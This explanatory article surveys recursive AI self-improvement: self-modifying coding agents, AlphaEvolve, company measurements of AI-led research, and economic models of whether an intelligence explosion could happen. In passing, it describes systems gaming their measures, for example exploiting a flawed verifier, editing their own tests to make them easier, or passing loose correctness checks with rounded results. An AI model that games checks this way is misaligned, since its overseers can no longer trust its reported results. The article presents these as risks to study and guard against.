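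A developer could replace the experiment with a simulation or with another model that predicts the result. This would be much faster, but the loop would reward any answer that exploits the replacement's mistakes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly says that when a language model acts as the judge, the rewards can be no better than the judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that synthetic data could cause model collapse in fields where answers are hard to verify, including scientific hypotheses, strategic planning and creative writing. It describes training separate verifier models for these fields as a largely theoretical solution.

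Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful, because people learn from problems they set themselves even though they can't check their answers perfectly. This suggests that a system doesn't need a perfect verifier. But people don't rely on their own judgement alone, since they also find out from colleagues and failed experiments when they are wrong.

For many jobs, developers could collect more data from people instead. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. This could help a model reach the level of those people. For examples better than the best experts can give, the model would have to make its own, which Forethought expects to be harder but not impossible. In biology, it would also need results from experiments nobody has done yet.

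## Can a system improve its own methods?

A developer who is short of data, chips or researchers can look for methods that need less of what is scarce. If an AI system finds such a method and it leads to a better AI system, that system may find more. How close an experiment comes to this cycle depends on what the system can change.

### Three things a system can change

A cook who wants to serve more meals can rearrange the kitchen, find a quicker way to chop onions, or train a better cook as a replacement. An AI system has similar options:

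| What changes | Example | How people measure the improvement | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program around a fixed model | Tools for editing files | Share of benchmark tasks solved | Researchers, who choose the benchmark |
| One component of training or hardware use | Code that multiplies large tables of numbers | Running time, as long as the results stay correct | An engineer, who writes the scoring program |
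| The design of a successor | A new training method | Abilities of the finished model, and how fast successive models improve | The company's researchers and managers |

Testing a change to the surrounding program or to one component usually takes minutes or hours. Testing a new model design can take months and a great deal of compute. Credit for a new model is also hard to assign because so many people and AI systems contribute to it. A faster component makes the next model cheaper to train, but not more capable unless the developer spends the savings on improving it.

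### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. In practice such proofs are almost never possible. A new testing tool, for example, might help one coding agent (a model with software that lets it read, write and run code) and confuse another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests changes to see whether they help, without requiring a proof.

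They began with a deliberately simple agent. It consisted of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a short program that gave it two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. The model's weights never changed, but the agent could edit the program. Each of the 80 rounds went as follows:

1. Selection software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
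2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last rule was useful. Twice in the main run, a change lowered an agent's score, but a descendant of that agent later beat all its predecessors.

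On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in Python software, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Luck may explain part of this difference. If 20 agents could each solve 30% of the full benchmark, the luckiest would typically score about 42% on a test of 50 tasks.

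Some of the new features were better tools, such as one that replaced a single passage instead of a whole file. Others had the agent attempt a task several times and ask a model to pick the best solution, which raises the score partly by using more inference compute.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and the gains tapered off quickly. This suggests that the improved agents were better at modifying code than the original. Another version kept no archive, so each change built on the latest agent, and a single bad change could hold back everything after it.

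The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the final one scored 59.5%. An agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a small gain over the original program's 20.0%.

The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench but fell short of the best closed ones. It started from a very simple program, so much of its progress was catching up with techniques that human designers already used. This took about two weeks of computing. The system couldn't change its model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parent agents and deciding which agents to keep. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent which solves more coding tasks is better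 at improving itself.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) does not rely on part of that assumption. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the machine guides its search by a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 40% and none of its descendants does better than 42%, while another scores 35% but has a descendant that scores 50%. A search based only on each agent's own score would favour the first, but the second is the more promising line.

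Hyperagents, another system from 2026, removes a different limit. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and it made gains in more than one field. An agent that is bad at diagnosing its own failures could then rewrite its method of diagnosis. But it still needs a test to identify which rewrites are improvements. If the system could also edit the test, the simplest way to raise its score would be to make the test easier.

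### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) also keeps a collection of programs and improves them by trial and error. But these programs solve a problem that the user sets, while AlphaEvolve's own code stays the same. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and usually supplies the evaluator, a program that scores solutions.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. AlphaEvolve asks language models to change some of the better programs, then runs the results through the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to encryption software on Google's AI chips, adds that only correct programs with high scores go back into the collection. AlphaEvolve can also keep separate populations, so that one good program doesn't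 crowd out different ideas that might eventually lead to better programs.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and multiplying matrices among AlphaEvolve's uses. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Novikov and colleagues, who introduced AlphaEvolve, reported that it made one piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster on average, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. They also reported that it found a better scheduling rule, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, the faster code is a case of an AI system helping to train its successor, though the help was small.

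Open versions of AlphaEvolve followed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating the original's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's software.

AlphaEvolve can't change the objective it is given, and choosing the right one takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out what to tell it to optimise. They often noticed a missing requirement only when they saw the results.

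### Large gains on one task

Why did 23% become 1%? If a job takes 100 hours and one step takes 5 of them, making that step 23% faster saves slightly less than an hour. The code that AlphaEvolve improved must therefore have taken up about 5% of the training time. Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

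1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the time (*p*) | Speed-up of that step (*s*) | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 52 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 52 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 52 | 8.5 |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and is asked to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

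This is a large improvement in the models, but Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speed-up. The result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains a leading model, so there is less to gain. Even if Claude could make all of a company's training code run 52 times as fast, researchers would still have to decide what to train and work out what the results meant.

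Automating some tasks can also add to the work that remains. Claude now writes code at Anthropic faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

### Better scores without better systems

The gain on a single task may also be smaller than it seems. An engineer who wants faster training code has to define "faster" and "correct". If the correctness check compares only the first three digits of each result, a model can speed up the code by rounding off the rest. The score improves, but the trained network may be worse. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

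Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Python tasks alone. It did slightly better on Python than the version that practised on all the languages, but worse on the other languages.

A research project at Anthropic had a similar problem. The company gave Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would when trained on correct answers. If these two levels were 60 and 80 points on some test, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would score 50%.

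Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the method they found worked less well for its intended purpose, because it didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

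A company can guard against this by testing each discovery on problems that were not used to find it, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tried their agents on a second benchmark. Such tests cost little for a coding tool, but the convincing test of a training method is a full-sized training run, which few companies can afford to repeat.

### How much research AI systems do

Designing a successor involves many kinds of work, so companies have started to estimate how much of it AI systems do. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the two levels that matter most now. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

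Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no area the company measured had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The percentages depend heavily on where a rater draws the line between collaborating and leading. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all across it.

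OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The ratio also includes time that agents spend on approaches that fail.

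The intern needs a lot of supervision. Over the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also reports that very little of what its agents write is high-level planning, and that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

OpenAI found that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Naam, who thinks METR's time horizons overstate progress on ordinary work, reads OpenAI's charts of real research tasks as flat. Neither reading shows how much the agents improved, because researchers choose which tasks to give them. Researchers who get good results from an agent will probably try it on harder problems, so the success rate could stay level even if the agent has improved.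 The rate could also rise because researchers have learned which tasks to avoid.

A more direct test would be to ask researchers whether they would accept the work. Suppose a team gives agents the question behind its unpublished paper. The agents might write all the code and run every experiment without a mistake, and the team might still reject the result because the experiments don't answer the question. A success rate based on working code would miss this failure. OpenAI says people still do most of the planning, so its success rates don't show how well agents would do without that help.

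Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that replaced the researcher would have to do well in both situations.

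### Measuring the overall pace

None of these figures shows whether AI models are improving faster than they used to. Surveys of the people who build them are another possible source of evidence. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower. METR (2026) reviewed the company's use of an earlier staff survey in May and considered that survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Developers are also poor at judging how much AI helps them.

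Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a sustained factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check. Its staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence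 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate depends on the choice of data. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

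Progress can accelerate without AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration there. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August. The estimate is too uncertain to tell whether the true figure is above or below 2.

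Employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That could be true even if progress is only 1.9 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, making 52% of the work 12 times as fast would produce this result if the rest went no faster. The employees may also have overestimated the gain, as people in such surveys tend to do.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports two reasons why METR's figure could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved more on these than in general. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison.

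Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make the report harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

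## Does each improvement make the next one easier?

If AI systems make research twice as fast but then stop getting better at it, progress continues at the new speed. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research more than the rising difficulty of the next one slows it down. The argument that this will happen goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good.

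### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. His argument has five steps:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than people are.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can design a better one still, and so on.
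5. There is "unquestionably" an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good only implied the fourth step. The third step is reasonable, since a better designer than the people who designed the first machine should be able to improve on their work, unless it was already close to the best possible design.

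The fifth step doesn't follow from the others. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, and its successors score 110, 115 and 117.5, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. Or suppose every gain is 10 points, but each takes twice as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes 512 years.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needed a further premise, that machines get better at designing machines faster than the design problem gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism and add that a shortage of some other input could also prevent an explosion.

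### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued against Good's conclusion. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, and a child who grows up without other people doesn't learn to speak. Most of what a scientist can do depends on books, instruments and colleagues. Improving a single brain or program would therefore leave most of the limits on it in place.

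He also argued that self-improving systems already exist and don't improve explosively. Science, for example, produces computers and microscopes, which help scientists do more science. The number of scientists has grown enormously, but Chollet judged that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. He attributed this to new bottlenecks: the remaining problems are harder, students need longer to learn what is already known, and larger fields are harder to coordinate.

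Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in the same year. He pointed out that human brains evolved for life on the savannah but can design rockets, which chimpanzees can't do in any environment. A better brain can therefore achieve much more in the same world. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without using records of human games, gives this some support, but a program designed to cure a disease would still need a laboratory.

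In earlier work, Yudkowsky answered the example of science by arguing that it improves scientists' tools but not their brains. If each discovery also made every scientist cleverer, the history of science might have looked very different. He has also argued from evolution that brains don't become much harder to improve. Our ancestors' brains roughly quadrupled in size over a few million years, with no sign that each addition took evolution far longer than the last.

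Yudkowsky identifies a real difference between science and a self-improving AI system, but this doesn't show that the AI system would accelerate. Progress speeds up as researchers get better and slows down as problems get harder, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Chollet's example helps estimate the second effect, because it suggests how many more researchers a field needs to keep advancing at the same speed.

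### Thorstad's objection to hyperbolic growth

Under exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord describes a 1985 example by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers that run on those computers take over the work. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on. The speed becomes infinite after four years.

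The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence needs very strong evidence. In the history of technology, improvements have often become harder to make over time. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that growth eventually meets bottlenecks and physical limits, and that performance often grows more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a fairly steady rate while their computing power has grown exponentially.

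Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. A player with an Elo rating 400 above an opponent's should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and a lead of 800 raises the ratio to about 100 to 1. If the player's rating rises steadily while the opponent's stays the same, this ratio grows exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so the same progress could look linear on one measure and explosive on another.

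Thorstad's argument about how long such growth could last is stronger. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth. He compares a hyperbolic curve with an exponential one, which can describe a growing population well until food or space runs out. But capabilities could grow a thousandfold before levelling off, which would be enough for most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion.

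### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that includes both the number of researchers and the rising difficulty of their work:

rate of improvement = *c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

*L* is the amount of research labour, *A* is the level of technology, and *c* is a constant. For AI, *A* usually means software efficiency. If new methods reach the same performance with a third of the compute, *A* has tripled.

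The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^*λ*. The rate doubles if *λ* is 1 but rises by only 41% if *λ* is 0.5, perhaps because some teams run the same experiments.

The exponent *β* (beta) shows how quickly progress gets harder. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = *c* × *L*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

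If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology, *A*, divides its growth rate by 2^*β*. A *β* of 0 means ideas don't get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

For the growth rate to stay constant, *L*^*λ* must rise as fast as *A*^*β*. Each doubling of research labour then produces *λ*/*β* doublings of technology. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is 2 and the number of researchers doubles every year, software efficiency doubles twice a year.

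Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and their developer gets no more compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* in the last equation, and adjusting the constant to *c*′, gives

growth rate = *c*′ × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^*β*, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if *r* is greater than 1.

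The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 1.6 | 0.625 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth doubling | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 4.7 years | 30 years |

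Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. When *r* is 1.6, each doubling takes 81% as long as the last, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency after 5.3 years and must stop applying before then. Ord shows that with a different equation, in which each researcher's contribution rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite.

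Automation could speed up progress a great deal even if *r* is below 1, because switching from people to AI systems may add a huge number of researchers. Suppose software efficiency had been doubling every 12 months, and automation multiplies the research workforce by 100. With *λ* at 0.5, research becomes ten times as fast, so the next doubling takes about five weeks. With *β* at 0.8, each later doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The first eleven doublings take just under four years instead of eleven. By then the software is about 2,000 times as efficient, and the pace is back to one doubling a year.

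Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large such a workforce might be. Their co-authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The group calculates that OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for error, the group gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

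### Estimates of the returns to research

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill compared the number of published papers, as a measure of research effort, with estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient. Their central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

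The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the field with the highest estimate, the 90% credible interval is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would slow down.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research effort. A count of papers about language, for example, leaves out the computer vision research that largely produced residual connections, a technique language models depend on. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency tripled each year. With compute given two thirds of the weight, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency. These figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, just below the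 threshold.

That estimate of *r* may be too low, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own research. Counting academic research would lower the estimated growth of research input and so raise the estimate of *r*.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. They start from the recent pace of progress, with training efficiency doubling about every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

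This timetable is less certain than the claim that *r* exceeds 1. A *λ* of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope the ratio of the exponents is still reliable, even though the data can't determine each one well. But the timetable also depends on the difference between the exponents. If both were half as large, *r* would be the same, but reaching ten times today's pace would take about 32 months.

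Chan and colleagues give several other reasons why the true value of *r* could be higher or lower:

- **Growing compute.** The data come from years in which developers rapidly increased their compute. Some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The estimates may therefore credit software with gains that depended on more compute, which would make *r* too high.
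- **Missing improvements.** Most estimates cover pre-training but leave out better post-training and better software around the model. Including these could raise *r*.
- **Better researchers.** The model treats progress as an increase in the number of researchers, but a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If AI systems also become cleverer, research could speed up by more than the model predicts.

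The derivation also assumes that automated researchers are the only input that matters. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding experimental compute fixed would cut each estimate to about a third of its value, which puts them all below 1.

Ord notes that models of this kind describe an explosion in efficiency, not intelligence, because they concern running copies of the same researcher more efficiently. He thinks they may still give a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that would help more. However, the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of *r* used to calculate it.

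### How strong is the feedback now?

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly the present mixture of people and AI systems responds to better models. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration combines three links:

1. More efficient algorithms make models more capable. Data on training compute suggest that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.
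2. More capable models make research more productive. The size of this effect is the least certain part of the calculation.
3. More research makes algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency once, because both have been tripling every year.

The loop can sustain itself only if each gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

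To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies then didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from AI, which is 9% per point, compounded.

The estimate is rough and probably too high. Anthropic's staff estimated the fourfold figure for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the company considers that figure too high. If the true gain were twofold, the estimate would be about 4% per point. Faster engineers also speed up only the part of research that depends on labour.

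However, 9% is an average over more than a year. If gains rose from 5% per point at the beginning to 13% at the end, the average would be the same, but the latest gains would be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, because GPT-5 helped researchers much more than GPT-2 did. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

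METR's experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, had less favourable results. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors could still make training 1% faster for about $2,500 worth of labour. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, but they suggest that agents quickly exhaust the easy improvements.

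### Why the two results are compatible

Chan and colleagues think a software-driven explosion is possible, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is currently too weak for one. Whitfill co-wrote both the paper that supplied the estimates of *r* and the one that produced the 9% figure. The two results are compatible because *r* above 1 means that progress would accelerate after AI systems had taken over all the research, while the 9% figure concerns how much improving the models helps research today.

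One can compare the two using the same test. Under full automation, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many researchers. At 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, or 0.56 of a doubling. Multiplying by *r* gives the number of further doublings of efficiency that result, and progress accelerates if this number is above 1:

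| *r* | Today, at 9% per point | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Cunningham and colleagues' assumption) | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 (Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate) | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate) | 1.07 | 1.9 |

The combination is only approximate, because the two papers measure research effort differently. With an *r* of 1.9, the feedback would already be strong enough for acceleration if each point added 9%, but not if each point added 4%. A better estimate of *r* alone would therefore not show whether acceleration has begun.

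The speed of progress also can't show whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a number similar to the reproduction number of an infectious disease, the number of people each patient infects. He divides the strength of the feedback from AI improvement by the rate at which research gets harder. If the result is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one model to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. In his simplest mathematical model, hiring more people or buying more compute speeds up progress but doesn't change this number. So METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast is compatible with a number above or below 1. The number could also pass 1 well before anyone noticed an acceleration.

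Acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose a method of building AI has some maximum capability, and research becomes twice as hard each time the remaining distance to that maximum halves. If the number starts at 2 and the feedback stays equally strong, it falls to 1 halfway to the maximum, and progress then stops amplifying itself. A new method could raise the maximum and start the acceleration again.

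Burtsev also shows that measuring one laboratory may not be enough to tell whether improvement can sustain itself. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 as much at the same laboratory and 0.4 as much at the other, which learns from it. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but the two together can, because the total is 1.1.

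### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs only the abilities that help improve AI, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow capabilities". They use "broad capabilities" for those that affect the rest of the economy. A system could become much better at optimising training code without getting better at managing a hospital. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, because developers can check improvements to algorithms precisely and with few resources.

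This distinction complicates the 15% threshold, which relies on a single index for all capabilities. A model could gain a point on that index by improving at competition mathematics without getting any better at choosing experiments. That point would affect research very differently from one gained through abilities that researchers use every day.

Even within AI research, progress may come in spurts. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. An AI system that was excellent at optimizing code could speed up progress for a while and then run out of improvements. Other parts of AI research, such as designing new kinds of models, have more room for improvement but are slower and more expensive to test.

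A narrow acceleration could still lead to a broad one. While trying to raise a benchmark score, a system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and updates its own weights safely during use. Cunningham and colleagues mention such a discovery as a way for narrow progress to become broad quickly. The discovery would also bring AI closer to general intelligence as Chollet defines it.

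## What could still limit self-improvement?

An *r* above 1 leads to acceleration only if extra AI researchers can keep producing extra progress. They might run out of compute for experiments or have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI systems can't. Each round of improvement also takes time, however many researchers there are.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when a café that runs out of cow's milk uses oat milk. The staff and the oven in the bakery example are complements, because extra staff can't make up for a lack of oven space. In AI research, the question is whether labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. A team with few chips might compensate by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully. But if every good idea eventually needs a large, expensive test, adding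 researchers will only lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma). If researchers' wages double while the price of compute stays the same, a company that minimises its costs will multiply its compute per researcher by 2^*σ*. The ratio doesn't change if *σ* is 0, and it quadruples if *σ* is 2. Economists call inputs complements when *σ* is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

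In the standard formula, with equal weights for compute (*K*) and labour (*L*),

research effort = (½*K*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

The table shows how much research effort rises if compute stays fixed and only labour increases. The rows for 0 and 1 use the values that the formula approaches there:

| *σ* | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
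| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 |

When *σ* is below 1, effort soon reaches a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that progress could then accelerate without more compute only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. They consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too. When *σ* is above 1, acceleration requires *r* to exceed 1. When *σ* is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in the formula. If that weight is one third, *r* must exceed 3, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

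### Must experiments grow with the models?

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how companies responded to prices. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers.

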